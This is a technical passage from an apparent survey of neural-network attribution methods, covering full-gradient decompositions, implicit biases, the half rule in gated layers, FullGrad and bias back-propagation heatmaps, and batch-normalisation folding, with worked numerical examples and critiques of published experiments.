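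Armenta confirmed on a three-layer sigmoid network that the extended decomposition is exact. Exactness alone shows little, because Srinivas and Fleuret define an implicit bias as anything the input gradient does not account for, which gives every differentiable function a complete decomposition. The decomposition is informative because the tangent lines assign the remainder to particular units. An implicit bias also changes whenever z changes, so unlike a ReLU network's bias contributions, it is not constant over any region.

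There is a way to avoid the implicit bias. Instead of the slope of the tangent, one can use the quotient σ(z)/z, which is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the point (z, σ(z)). Multiplying this slope by z gives σ(z) with nothing left over. At z = 2 the two slopes compare as follows:

| Activation function | Value | Tangent slope | Implicit bias | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
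| GELU | 1.954 | 1.085 | −0.216 | 0.977 |
| tanh | 0.964 | 0.071 | 0.823 | 0.482 |
| Sigmoid | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.671 | 0.440 |

Where tanh and the sigmoid level off, the tangent is nearly flat, so the implicit bias accounts for most of the unit's value. The quotient instead assigns all of the unit's value to the pre-activation.

Ancona and colleagues proved that the scores from layer-wise relevance propagation equal the inputs multiplied by a modified gradient, in which the quotient σ(z)/z replaces the derivative at every unit. For ReLUs the quotient equals the derivative, which gives a second proof that the method equals gradient-times-input in ReLU networks.

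The quotient works poorly when σ(0) is not zero. The sigmoid is 0.5 at zero, so its quotient is about 50 at z = 0.01 and about −50 at z = −0.01. Ancona and colleagues trained convolutional networks with four activation functions on MNIST. With the sigmoid and with softplus, a smoothed ReLU that is also positive at zero, relevance propagation concentrated its scores on a few pixels and produced no meaningful heatmap. They suspected these large quotients were the cause. Tanh is zero at zero, so its quotient is the average slope between 0 and z and stays between 0 and 1.

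Armenta prefers the quotient because it keeps the knowledge matrix the same size for every activation function, whereas the tangent approach needs an additional term for every unit. But the quotient's scores don't describe how the output responds to small changes, and even the input scores can depend on the network's implementation. For the sigmoid, σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1 at every x, so a network with two sigmoid units can compute the constant 1. The quotients give x a score of σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1, although x has no effect on the output. With tangents, the slopes cancel, so x gets a score of 0 and the two implicit biases together account for the 1. In a network that just outputs a bias of 1, x also gets a score of 0. The tangent approach still divides the remainder arbitrarily among units, but the total is f(x) − J·x and therefore depends only on the function.

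### Products in gated layers

Gradient-times-input can also fail to sum to the output when a network multiplies activations together. Most current language models do this in gated layers, whose gates can take values other than the 0 or 1 of a ReLU unit. For each hidden unit, such a layer computes two weighted sums of its input, p and q. It passes p through the SiLU, a smooth function equal to p times the sigmoid of p, and multiplies the result by q.

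Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, needed scores that add up from layer to layer, so that they could trace which units produce a given prediction. They first make the SiLU linear by holding the sigmoid of p at its current value, s. This is the quotient slope again, since SiLU(p)/p = s. The unit then computes

h = s·p·q.

There are no biases in the layers as they write them, so p and q both double when the input doubles, and h quadruples. Positive homogeneity has degree one, but this function is homogeneous of degree two, and for a function of degree k Euler's identity reads

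Σ x_i · ∂h/∂x_i = k·h.

Gradient-times-input therefore gives 2h. The product rule assigns the full value of h to p and again to q. With a single input x = 1, p = 2x and q = 3x, the frozen multiplier is 0.881 and h is 5.28, but the score of x is 10.57. The error compounds with depth, so a path through two gated layers would be counted four times.

Arora and colleagues correct this with the half rule, taken from work on layer-wise relevance propagation. The backward pass divides the gradient by two at each such product, so p and q each receive half of h. In the example, the score of x falls to 5.28. The equal split is a convention, since any two shares that add up to one would give the right total. But for one frozen unit, the rule agrees with integrated gradients from a baseline of zero, because the gradient of a degree-two function at αx is α times its gradient at x, and the average of α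 between 0 and 1 is one half.

The half rule works with biases if one treats them as extra inputs. Let p = 2x + 1 and q = 3x, without the multiplier s. At x = 1 the product is 9. The score of x is 15 and the score of the bias is 3, which sum to 18, twice the output. Halving the scores gives 7.5 and 1.5, which sum to 9.

The half rule is one part of a method called RelP, which also treats attention weights and normalisation factors as constants in the backward pass. Arora and colleagues tested RelP on the language model Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences that test subject-verb agreement in number. They kept the highest-scoring individual units and replaced the activations of the others with averages. About 200 units reproduced the model's preference for the correct verb almost fully. RelP needed fewer units than integrated gradients and one backward pass instead of ten. This supports the method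 as a whole but does not show how much of the improvement comes from the half rule.

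## Turning bias contributions into heatmaps

The full-gradient decomposition gives a score to every bias, but a heatmap needs one score per pixel. In 2019, two groups of researchers proposed ways to assign the bias contributions to pixels. FullGrad places each contribution at its unit's position in the image and adds up the results, which gives clear heatmaps that no longer sum to the output. Bias back-propagation divides the offset among the pixels, so the pixel scores still sum exactly to the output, but its users have to decide how to divide it.

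### Why convolutional biases form maps

A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights, called a filter, across the image and adds the same bias b at every position, producing a grid of units called a channel. The derivative of the output with respect to the pre-activation at position i, δ_i, depends on the gates and weights above that unit, so the contributions b·δ_i vary across the image and form a map.

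For example, suppose a channel has three positions, a bias of 2 and derivatives of 3, 0 and −1. Its map is 6, 0 and −2, which sums to 4. The derivative of the output with respect to the shared bias is 3 + 0 − 1 = 2, so the bias contribution as defined earlier is also 2 × 2 = 4.

Each unit responds to a patch of the layer below centred on the unit's position, so the map lines up with the image. When Srinivas and Fleuret displayed these maps for VGG-16, no intermediate layer's map outlined the object satisfactorily, but the combined map did.

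### The FullGrad map

The combined map is

S(x) = ψ(J ⊙ x) + Σ_ℓ Σ_c ψ(b_c·δ_c),

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, ℓ runs over the convolutional layers, c runs over the channels of each layer, and δ_c is the grid of derivatives for channel c. The function ψ processes each map in three steps. It takes absolute values, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and enlarges the map to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the new pixels with weighted averages of nearby values.

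Taking absolute values hides whether a contribution is evidence for or against a class. It also prevents contributions from cancelling, so the total can become far too large. In the worked network at (2, 1), the bias contributions sum to −3, but their absolute values sum to 25.

Rescaling removes the size of the contributions. It also removes the bias itself, as a comparison of two channels with the same derivatives shows:

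| Step | Bias of 2 | Bias of −0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions | 6, 0, −2 | −0.06, 0, 0.02 |
| Absolute values | 6, 0, 2 | 0.06, 0, 0.02 |
| Rescaled | 1, 0, 0.33 | 1, 0, 0.33 |

The bias multiplies every value in its channel, so it cancels when the map is rescaled to a fixed range. As the formula is written, the biases affect the FullGrad map only through the gates and through whether each bias is zero, so a bias of 0.000001 adds a full-strength map while a bias of 0 adds nothing. If the software rescales a whole layer at once, the relative sizes of the biases within that layer still matter. The map is closer to a sum of normalised gradient magnitudes than to a picture of what the biases contribute. This makes it less vulnerable to the arbitrary divisions described earlier, since a cancelling pair of biases has the same effect whether they are ±100 or ±1,000,000. But it also means good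 results for FullGrad are weak evidence that bias contributions matter.

Rescaling also gives every channel the same maximum. The convolutional layers of VGG-16 have 4,224 channels in total, so the gradient-times-input map is only one of more than 4,000 maps in the sum.

Enlarging the maps loses spatial detail. For a 224-by-224-pixel image, the last convolutional layers of VGG-16 have 14-by-14 grids, so each value spreads over roughly 16 by 16 pixels. A unit in the last of these layers can depend on a region of 196 by 196 pixels, but its contribution appears only near the centre of that region. A reviewer of Srinivas and Fleuret's paper worried that this would make the heatmaps less precise.

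The final sum doesn't show which layers and channels made a pixel bright. Another reviewer expected the maps to keep their signs until after this sum, which would let opposite contributions cancel. Srinivas and Fleuret instead process each channel before summing, because they found that this gave the sharpest heatmaps.

FullGrad leaves out the biases in fully connected layers because they have no position in the image. In VGG-16, these are the biases of the last three layers, including the output bias. Srinivas and Fleuret state that omitting ψ and summing over all positions would give the exact output, but this requires adding the fully connected biases back. They describe the heatmap as approximate and note that their impossibility result applies to it, as it does to any saliency map.

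This omission makes the FullGrad map of a network like VGG-16 fail the same randomisation test as gradient-only methods, because changing the output bias changes the output but not the map. A reviewer asked Srinivas and Fleuret for experimental results on this test, but the published paper gives only the theoretical argument that the full decomposition passes.

### The 2019 experiments

Srinivas and Fleuret first tested FullGrad by removing pixels from ImageNet photographs and measuring how much the output of VGG-16 changed. Such tests usually remove the most salient pixels, on the assumption that this should change the output a lot. But blacking out pixels creates sharp edges that distort the network's output, and in their trials several saliency methods did no better than random removal. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore removed the least salient pixels, which should change the output as little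 as possible.

Srinivas and Fleuret compared FullGrad with the gradient alone, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and random removal. Grad-CAM adds up the activation maps of a late convolutional layer, weighting each channel by its average gradient, and keeps only the positive part. The output changed least when they removed the pixels that FullGrad ranked least salient. One reviewer asked why removing the least salient pixels would not create edges too. They say only that their version reduces the problem. Smooth heatmaps may still have an advantage, because blacking out one continuous stretch of background creates fewer edges than blacking out scattered pixels.

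The second test, remove-and-retrain, deletes the pixels that a saliency method ranks highest from every image in a dataset and trains a new classifier on what is left. The more the accuracy falls, the better the method identified useful pixels. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, Srinivas and Fleuret used a 9-layer VGG network and averaged three runs. FullGrad lowered the accuracy more than the gradient, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and a squared version of SmoothGrad did. They caution that the new classifier can use cues that the original ignored, including the positions of the missing pixels.

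Both tests used VGG networks, although a reviewer had asked for at least one other architecture. Grabska-Barwińska later evaluated how bias parameters affect visual explanations in more than 20 ImageNet classifiers.

Neither test depends much on whether a pixel counts for or against a class. A reviewer therefore asked for digit flipping, a test from the DeepLIFT paper that tries to turn an MNIST 8 into a 3 by removing the pixels that favour 8 over 3. Srinivas and Fleuret added it to their supplement, along with the removal of the least salient pixels on MNIST:

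| Method | Digit flipping: shift in log-odds from 8 to 3 (higher is better) | Pixel removal: relative output change after removing 50%, 70% and 90% (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.41 ± 8.21 | 0.82, 0.98, 1.12 |
| Gradient | 11.92 ± 17.99 | 0.29, 0.52, 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 10.81 ± 20.11 | 0, 0.004, 0.44 |
| FullGrad, absolute values | 8.26 ± 21.44 | 0.06, 0.08, 0.55 |
| FullGrad, signs kept | 12.93 ± 18.20 | 0.19, 0.34, 0.63 |

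With absolute values, FullGrad was worse at digit flipping than every method except random removal. With signs, it had the highest average, but its lead of about 1 over the plain gradient is tiny compared with the spread of the results. Keeping the signs made FullGrad worse at pixel removal, where integrated gradients did best. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that integrated gradients benefits from MNIST's nearly black-and-white pixels. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero. Most of an MNIST image is black, so the first pixels removed are already black, and replacing them with black changes nothing.

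Neither version of FullGrad in the table uses rescaling. Srinivas and Fleuret found that leaving it out helped with pixel removal on MNIST but not on ImageNet or CIFAR-100, and that keeping the signs worsened results on both of their main tests. They conclude that no method or form of processing was consistently best, and advise practitioners to choose the processing according to the evaluation that matters for their application. The choice matters because the same bias contributions can produce quite different heatmaps, but someone who wants to understand a new network rarely has an evaluation with known answers to guide it.

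Keeping the signs can also mislead. In the reviewer's earlier example, y = 10 − ReLU(b − x) with b = 5 and x = 2, a signed map would show 2 − 5 = −3 at the position of x, although raising x raises the output. With absolute values the map would show 7, which does not show the direction of the effect. The reviewer also did not want FullGrad to repeat the history of guided backpropagation, whose attractive heatmaps became popular in biology and medicine despite highlighting irrelevant features.

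### FullGrad in 2026

The reviewer's concern about class sensitivity reappears in *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?* by Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), who study networks that look for surface defects on industrial parts. Each network has one output for "defect" and one for "background". In the two examples they display, the FullGrad maps for the two outputs are nearly identical, while the Grad-CAM maps highlight complementary areas. They classify FullGrad as class-agnostic and suggest that the early layers it uses have not yet learned to distinguish the classes.

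The absolute values offer a simpler explanation. In a two-class network trained with softmax, each training step pushes the two logits in opposite directions, so they often end up close to negatives of each other. A channel that contributes 6, 0 and −2 to one logit would then contribute about −6, 0 and 2 to the other, and taking absolute values and rescaling would turn both into about 1, 0 and 0.33. Grad-CAM keeps only positive values, so the same sign reversal would produce complementary maps. Dong and colleagues do not test either explanation. The decomposition is computed for one chosen logit, so keeping the signs would preserve any class information that the absolute values remove.

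Dong and colleagues use the insensitivity to find defects the network missed. When the network reports no defect, they measure how much the FullGrad map overlaps with each of the two Grad-CAM maps, and flag the image if the overlap is clearly larger for "defect". On a test set with 110 defective parts, the network missed 19 defects. The method flagged 10 of them, along with 64 sound parts. Flagging predictions with a confidence below 0.95 caught only 2 missed defects, but flagged only 13 sound parts. With either method, about one in seven flagged parts had a missed defect, so a higher confidence threshold might have worked as well.

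Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) build on FullGrad in *Visualizing Uncertainty* to show which parts of an image make a network uncertain, either because evidence is missing or because it conflicts. They chose FullGrad because its decomposition is exact. That is a good reason, but a heatmap made from the decomposition is exact only if it keeps the signs, the magnitudes and the fully connected biases.

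They also argue that completeness resolves a known ambiguity of logits. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit changes the gradients but not the softmax probabilities. But the full-gradient decomposition also changes, because it must now sum to f(x) + g(x). If g(x) = 5x_1, the score of x_1 rises by 5x_1.

### Bias back-propagation

In *Bias Also Matters*, Wang and colleagues instead wanted to give each input a score β_i such that the scores sum to the offset c, partly because they had found that the offset alone often predicts the right class. Adding β_i to each input's gradient-times-input score gives a heatmap that sums to the output.

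Wang (2021), in *Robust Submodular Partitioning and Linear Models of Deep ReLU Networks*, a doctoral thesis by the paper's first author, sets out the algorithm in detail. It starts with the output bias and works down. Each unit p holds an amount β_p and passes all of it to the units or inputs that feed into it. Unit q in the layer below receives a share α_pq of that amount and adds its own bias contribution:

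β_q = b_q·δ_q + Σ_p α_pq·β_p, where Σ_q α_pq = 1 for each p.

The inputs have no biases, so for them only the second term remains. (The printed recursion omits the unit's index on the first term, but the total is correct only if each unit adds its own contribution.)

The total is exact because each unit passes on its full amount. In the worked network at (2, 1), the output bias supplies 1. The second hidden layer adds −9 and −1, bringing the total to −9, and the first adds −4 and 10, bringing it to −3. The inputs together receive this −3, however each unit divides its amount.

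Wang proposes three rules for the shares. Each depends on the terms t_q = w_pq·a_q that the layer below adds to the pre-activation of unit p:

- The first rule makes α_pq proportional to exp(−sign(b_p)·t_q/T). A negative bias goes mostly to the largest positive terms and a positive bias to the most negative ones, on the reasoning that the bias compensates for them.
- The second makes α_pq proportional to exp((m − t_q)/T), where m is the activation of p divided by the number of nonzero terms. It is meant to measure how far each term departs from an equal contribution.
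- The third ignores negative terms and divides β_p among the positive ones in proportion to their size.

The first two rules skip terms that are zero. The temperature T controls how unequal the shares are, and a very large T makes them equal. m is the same for every term of a unit, so it cancels when the shares are scaled to sum to 1. The second rule is therefore identical to the first for units with a positive bias, and it always gives the largest share to the smallest term, which is hard to reconcile with its stated purpose.

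### Many complete answers

The gradient-times-input scores at (2, 1) are 18 and −1, and the offset to share is −3. Equal shares give each input −1.5. Shares proportional to the scores give x_1 a fraction of 18/17 and x_2 a fraction of −1/17, or −3.18 and 0.18. The table adds Wang's rules and a rule that divides each unit's amount in proportion to all its incoming terms, positive and negative:

| Sharing rule | Shares of the offset | Final scores | Sum |
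|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | −1.5, −1.5 | 16.5, −2.5 | 14 |
| Proportional to gradient-times-input scores | −3.18, 0.18 | 14.82, −0.82 | 14 |
| Wang's first and second rules, T = 1 | −2.99, −0.01 | 15.01, −1.01 | 14 |
| Wang's third rule | −1, −2 | 17, −3 | 14 |
| Proportional to all terms, layer by layer | −1.13, −1.87 | 16.87, −2.87 | 14 |

(Wang's first two rules agree to two decimals here by coincidence.)

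Every row sums to the output, but a row with shares of 97 and −100 would too. Completeness constrains only the total, so it doesn't determine which sharing rule to use. The intercept of a linear model poses the same problem, but here the choice arises at every unit.

The last row matches the earlier scores from the simplest rule of layer-wise relevance propagation. The two always match because that rule divides all of a unit's relevance, including the part that came from biases, in proportion to the incoming terms. The rule therefore amounts to gradient-times-input plus one version of bias back-propagation, although its users see only the sum.

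We can rule out sharing the offset in proportion to the gradient-times-input scores, because this multiplies every score by f(x)/(J·x). That factor is 14/17 at (2, 1), but it becomes very large when the scores nearly cancel, and it reverses the sign of every score when their sum and the output have opposite signs. At (0, 0.9), for example, the score of x_2 changes from 0.9 to −1.1.

Wang's third rule fails whenever a unit has something to pass down but no positive incoming terms. At (−0.5, 2) in the worked network, only the hidden units a_1 and v are active. The output receives only a negative term from v, and v receives only a negative term from a_1, so the rule divides by zero for both. Equal shares avoid this failure, but they treat an input that barely affects a unit the same as one that dominates it. Wang acknowledges that there is no single best choice and allows any shares that sum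 to 1, including negative ones.

The experiments do not settle the choice of rule either. On ImageNet photographs, Wang compared the top 10% of pixels from bias back-propagation with the top 10% from gradient-times-input. Depending on the rule, between 55% and 59% of the first group were missing from the second. Wang considers the two kinds of heatmap complementary. In a photograph of a fireguard, for example, gradient-times-input highlighted the guard, and the bias scores also highlighted the fire. But if the heatmaps were unrelated, 90% of the pixels would be missing, so the maps overlap far more than chance, and the pixels that differ could be useful information or noise. In digit flipping on MNIST, all three rules performed comparably to integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which gives little reason to prefer one rule over another.

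## Folding batch normalisation into weights and biases

Many image classifiers add constants in both convolution and batch-normalisation layers. After training, one can merge each batch-normalisation layer into a neighbouring linear layer. This leaves the network's output, the gradient-times-input scores and the offset unchanged, but it changes how much each bias contributes to the offset. Heatmaps that depend on these contributions, or on the network's layer structure, can therefore change.

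### Batch normalisation at test time

Ioffe and Szegedy introduced batch normalisation in 2015 to speed up and stabilise training, during which a network processes images in batches. For each channel, a batch-normalisation layer subtracts the batch's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies by a trainable scale γ and adds a trainable shift β. The layer also keeps running averages of the means and variances. At test time it uses these stored values for every input and computes

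BN(z) = γ·(z − μ)/σ + β,

where μ is the running mean and σ is the square root of the running variance (plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). All four numbers are fixed, so this is an affine map.

Suppose the layer normalises the output of a linear layer, Wy + b. With r = γ/σ, the two layers together compute

r(Wy + b − μ) + β = (rW)y + r(b − μ) + β.

Batch-norm folding replaces a linear layer and the batch normalisation after it with a single equivalent linear layer. With r = γ/σ, this layer has weights rW and bias r(b − μ) + β, which is the effective bias. Each channel has its own γ, β, μ and σ, so each row of W is multiplied by its own r. Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues derive these formulas in *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) to apply layer-wise relevance propagation to normalised networks. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues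 call this kind of rewriting canonization in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022).

For example, take a linear layer z = 2x and a batch normalisation with a running mean of 3, a standard deviation of 2, a scale of 4 and a shift of 1. Together they compute

4·(2x − 3)/2 + 1 = 4x − 6 + 1 = 4x − 5.

At x = 5, the output is 15, the gradient-times-input score is 20 and the offset is −5. The offset is the sum of +1 from the trainable shift and −6 from the running mean. Someone who counted only the trainable biases would get 20 + 1 = 21 instead of 15.

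The names in common software make this mistake easy. The documentation of Zennit, an attribution library for PyTorch, lists a batch-normalisation layer's attributes as running_mean, running_var, weight, bias and eps, where "bias" is only the shift. To get the right total, one can treat the running mean as another parameter and multiply it by its derivative, which in the example gives −2·3 = −6.

Srinivas and Fleuret do count the running averages as "implicit biases", a term they also use for the constants from smooth activation functions. They report that implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit bias parameters in practical networks, but they give no figures.

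### Layers without a bias parameter

The linear layer z = 2x has no bias parameter, but its effective bias is −5. This design is common. A printout of the image classifier ResNet-18 in the course notebook *Explainable AI (XAI) and Grad-CAM* shows a first convolution without a bias, followed directly by a 64-channel batch normalisation, so the pair has 64 effective biases.

Designers leave out the convolution's bias because it has no effect during training. Adding b to every value in a batch also raises the batch's mean by b, so b cancels when the normalisation subtracts the mean. In the PyTorch forum thread *Use of BatchNorm1d seems to prevent some model parameters from being updated*, a user noticed that such a bias never changed. Someone who replied printed its gradients, which were smaller than 0.0000002.

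If the designer keeps the bias, it adds two terms to the bias contributions that cancel each other. A bias of 10 in the example's linear layer would raise the running mean from 3 to 13. The bias would then contribute 2·10 = 20 and the running mean 2·(−13) = −26, for the same total of −6 as before.

A network with batch normalisation can therefore have biases even if its convolutions have none. The constants in batch normalisation can also greatly affect the network's accuracy. In Grabska-Barwińska's survey of ImageNet classifiers, all the networks that were sensitive to losing their biases used batch normalisation.

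### Why training mode breaks the picture

Folding requires evaluation mode, in which the network uses its stored statistics. In training mode, the layer uses the mean and standard deviation of the current batch, so the output for one image depends on the other images in the batch. Even with the other images held fixed, the output is not affine in the image, because the image affects the mean and standard deviation.

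A batch of two inputs is an extreme case. The mean is halfway between the two values and the standard deviation is half the distance between them, so the larger input always normalises to 1 and the smaller to −1. In the example, the inputs 5 and 1 give outputs of 5 and −3 in training mode, compared with 15 and −1 in evaluation mode. In training mode, the inputs 5 and 4.9 would also give 5 and −3. Small changes to either input don't change the outputs, so the gradient and both gradient-times-input scores are zero.

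In larger batches the individual scores are usually not zero, but in this one-layer example each output's scores still sum to zero over all the inputs in the batch. This follows from Euler's identity, because multiplying every input in the batch by the same positive number leaves the normalised values unchanged, which makes each output homogeneous of degree zero in the whole batch. Running the network in training mode usually also updates the stored averages, which can alter later explanations even after the user switches back to evaluation mode.

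### Other layer orders

Architectures place batch normalisation at different points, and the place determines what folding involves. Pahde and colleagues work through three orders:

| Order of layers | Networks | How to fold |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, normalisation | VGG, ResNet, EfficientNet | Into the linear layer before it |
| ReLU, normalisation, linear | Relation Network | Into the linear layer after it |
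| Normalisation, ReLU, linear | DenseNet | Swap normalisation and ReLU, then fold into the linear layer after them |

When the normalisation comes before a linear layer, the pair computes W(r ⊙ (y − μ) + β) + b. The factor r now multiplies the columns of W, and the effective bias is

W(β − r ⊙ μ) + b.

The order of the two layers affects the constant. If the normalisation in the example acts on x first, it gives 2x − 5, and the linear layer doubles this to 4x − 10 instead of 4x − 5.

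In the Relation Network, which answers questions about pictures, the last normalisation in the image-processing part feeds a fully connected layer with 180 inputs. Only 48 of these are normalised image features, and the rest are coordinates and an encoding of the question. Of this layer's weights, folding must therefore change only those on the 48 image features.

#### Moving the ReLU

In a DenseNet, each block normalises the combined outputs of several earlier blocks. Other blocks normalise the same outputs differently, so one cannot fold a block's normalisation into the layers before it. One cannot fold it directly into the convolution after it either, because a ReLU separates the two. Pahde and colleagues solve this by moving the ReLU in front of the normalisation and changing the ReLU's threshold.

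The normalisation's output is zero at z = t, where

t = μ − β/r.

If r is positive, ReLU(BN(z)) equals BN(max(z, t)), and if r is negative, it equals BN(min(z, t)). The printed condition for a negative scale compares the input with −t, but it should compare it with t. With a mean of 3, a standard deviation of 2, a scale of 4 and a shift of 1, the normalisation computes 2z − 5 and t is 2.5. At z = 4, both expressions give 3. At z = 1, ReLU(BN(z)) gives ReLU(−3) = 0 and BN(max(z, t)) gives 2·2.5 − 5 = 0. In the rewritten form, the normalisation comes directly before the linear layer, so one can fold it into that layer's weights and biases.

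In the original network, an inactive unit adds nothing to the next layer. In the rewritten network, an inactive unit's thresholded ReLU outputs 2.5 instead of zero, so the unit adds +5 from the threshold and −5 from the normalisation, each multiplied by the next layer's weight. A full-gradient decomposition of the rewritten network has to include both terms.

The decomposition alone does not require folding, because the normalisation is already an affine layer with an effective bias of β − rμ, which is −5 here. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, mention a similar option for relevance propagation, which is to replace the normalisation with a 1×1 convolution.

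#### Zero padding

Convolutions often pad their input with zeros so that the filter can also cover the border. If the normalisation comes before the convolution, it adds its constant to the real values but not to the padding. A filter at the border therefore receives the constant from fewer positions than one in the middle.

Pahde and colleagues illustrate this with a normalisation that adds 1 to each value of a 3-by-3 input, followed by zero padding of width 1 and a 2-by-2 filter of ones. The folded constant is 4 at the four middle positions of the 4-by-4 output, 2 along the edges and 1 in the corners.

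An ordinary convolutional layer has one bias per channel, so it cannot store these values. One solution is to store the whole grid, and another is to pad the input with t, the value that the normalisation turns into zero. Here t is −1, and with this padding a single bias of 4 gives the correct output everywhere. For example, the filter at a corner covers one real value and three padded ones, so the constants there add up to 4 − 3 = 1.

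The grid of constants also affects FullGrad. When the software rescales the channel's map, it cancels a bias that is the same at every position, but not these constants. If the derivatives were the same at all 16 positions, the rescaled map would be 1 in the middle, 0.33 along the edges and 0 in the corners, a dark frame unrelated to the image. When the normalisation follows the convolution, as in VGG networks and ResNets, the effective bias is the same everywhere, so this problem does not arise.

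### Does folding change the explanation?

A reviewer of Srinivas and Fleuret's paper asked them to verify that merging batch normalisation into adjacent layers leaves their explanations unchanged. The paper's main text does not address this, although its pixel-removal test on ImageNet used a VGG-16 with batch normalisation. Merging leaves some parts of the decomposition unchanged but alters others.

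Folding does not change gradient-times-input or the total offset, because both depend only on the function near the input. It also does not change integrated gradients or SmoothGrad applied to gradients. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the same scores too, because constants cancel when it subtracts the reference activations, and the factors for the two layers multiply to give the factor for the folded layer.

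The individual bias contributions do change. Give the linear layer in the example a bias of 1, with the same normalisation as before:

4·(2x + 1 − 3)/2 + 1 = 4x − 3.

| How one lists the constants | Contributions | Sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, running mean and shift separately | 2, −6, 1 | −3 | 9 |
| Bias and normalisation separately | 2, −5 | −3 | 7 |
| Folded | −3 | −3 | 3 |

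All three lists are exact decompositions of the same function. When discussing the properties of their method, Srinivas and Fleuret assume "with no loss of generality" that the network has no batch normalisation. The claim of generality holds for the total but not for the separate contributions.

The effect of folding on the FullGrad map depends on how the software processes these contributions. Before folding, a convolutional channel with both kinds of constant can supply two maps, one for the convolution's bias and one for the normalisation. Both are multiples of the same grid of derivatives, so they become identical after absolute values and rescaling, and folding leaves only one. If every channel had two maps, the heatmap hardly changes, because folding halves every channel's bias contribution. It changes more if only some channels had two, or if the software rescales a whole layer at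 once. Without rescaling, the weight on the example channel's derivatives would fall from 7 to 3, while a channel whose constants don't cancel would keep its full weight.

Rescaling each channel also hides mistakes. If the code includes the shift but omits the running mean, the channel's map usually looks the same as the correct one. To find the mistake, one has to sum the unprocessed contributions and compare the total with the network's output.

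Folding can also change which inputs receive most of a bias in bias back-propagation, because Wang's first rule depends on the sign of the bias. Here, folding changes the linear layer's bias from 1 to −3, so the rule assigns most of the bias to the opposite inputs.

Scores for hidden layers depend on where one reads the activations. In the original example at x = 5, the linear layer outputs 10 and the derivative with respect to this value is 2, so activation times gradient is 20. The folded layer outputs 15 with a derivative of 1, so the same calculation gives 15. Grad-CAM has the same problem if the software reads its activation maps from a convolution. Reading them after the ReLU avoids this problem, unless folding also moves the ReLU.

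Pahde and colleagues also list guided backpropagation as unaffected by canonization. That is correct for the usual layer order, but not always for the DenseNet rewriting. Guided backpropagation passes only positive gradients back through each ReLU. When the scale is negative, moving the ReLU in front of the normalisation reverses the sign of the gradient reaching the ReLU, so the method would pass the gradients it previously blocked.

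### Batch normalisation and noisy heatmaps

Folding does not change gradient-times-input heatmaps, so it cannot remove any effect that batch normalisation has on them. Rao and colleagues found evidence of such an effect. They combined four ImageNet photographs into a two-by-two grid and measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on the correct photograph. Blurring the gradient-times-input heatmap improved this score considerably for VGG-19, which has no batch normalisation, but not for ResNets or for a version of VGG-19 with batch normalisation.

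In their explanation, normalisation centres the inputs to the next layer around zero. This makes the signs of the weighted inputs almost random and leaves the information about whether they count for or against a class in the normalisation's biases. The comparison between the two versions of VGG-19 makes batch normalisation a likely cause, but the explanation fits less well. In these networks a ReLU comes between the normalisation and the next convolution, so that convolution's inputs are never negative. The running mean could still contribute in another way, because a unit whose weighted inputs add up to a large positive number can be inactive if the running mean is larger. Rao and colleagues did not measure the bias contributions, which would help to test this.

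### Why relevance propagation changes

If every constant keeps its share of the relevance, layer-wise relevance propagation equals gradient-times-input in a ReLU network, and folding does not change the inputs' scores. Many users prefer rules without this property. One popular rule divides a unit's relevance only among the positive terms in its weighted sum, and its results depend on how the network is written.

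For example, suppose a linear layer computes x_1 − x_2, and batch normalisation with a scale of −1 only reverses the sign. At (1, 3), the linear layer gives −2 and the output is 2. The gradient-times-input scores are −1 for x_1 and 3 for x_2, so x_1 lowers the output and x_2 raises it.

Some implementations bypass the normalisation and pass its relevance of 2 straight to the linear layer. Only the x_1 term in x_1 − x_2 is positive, so x_1 receives all of the relevance, even though it lowered the normalisation's output. After folding, the layer computes −x_1 + x_2, and x_2 receives all of the relevance.

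When the normalisation follows the linear layer and its scale is positive, the factor r cancels in the shares, so folding and bypassing give the same shares unless the rule also counts biases. When the normalisation comes before the linear layer, r differs between the incoming channels, so folding can change the shares even if every scale is positive.

Pahde and colleagues say that canonization can overcome this dependence on implementation. It does so for batch normalisation, but not in general. Rao and colleagues built a counterexample with a VGG-19 whose output for each class could depend on only one photograph in a grid. They added a linear layer with two extra units, which summed the activations from the other photographs, one with a positive sign and one with a negative sign. The two sums cancelled in the next layer, so the output did not change. But the positive-terms rule passed relevance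 only through the positive sum, and almost all the relevance moved to photographs that could not affect the output.

Merging the two adjacent linear layers would undo this construction, though not a small variation in which two identical ReLU units each sum the other photographs' activations and feed into the next layer with opposite weights. Nobody would train such a network on purpose, but the example shows that a canonical form for batch normalisation does not make the rule depend only on the function the network computes.

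### Tests of folding

Guillemot and colleagues compared folding with bypassing for relevance propagation on two small image datasets. Their MNIST networks reached accuracies between 97.4% and 99.2%, and their CIFAR-10 network, with seven convolutional layers, reached 93.8%. They judged the heatmaps by eye, looking for strong contrast between the object and the background.

On MNIST, folding made little difference to the convolutional network's heatmaps, apart from slightly less relevance inside the loops of digits such as 0 and 9. On CIFAR-10, folding clearly improved the contrast, especially for photographs with uneven backgrounds. In fully connected networks with batch normalisation, the heatmaps highlighted the whole centre of the image and were unusable, with or without folding. A fully connected network without batch normalisation gave good heatmaps.

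These results show that folding changes the heatmaps, but they are weak evidence that it makes them more accurate. A network may rely on the background, in which case a heatmap that highlights only the object would be wrong. Guillemot and colleagues acknowledge that a quantitative measure would make the comparison more reliable.

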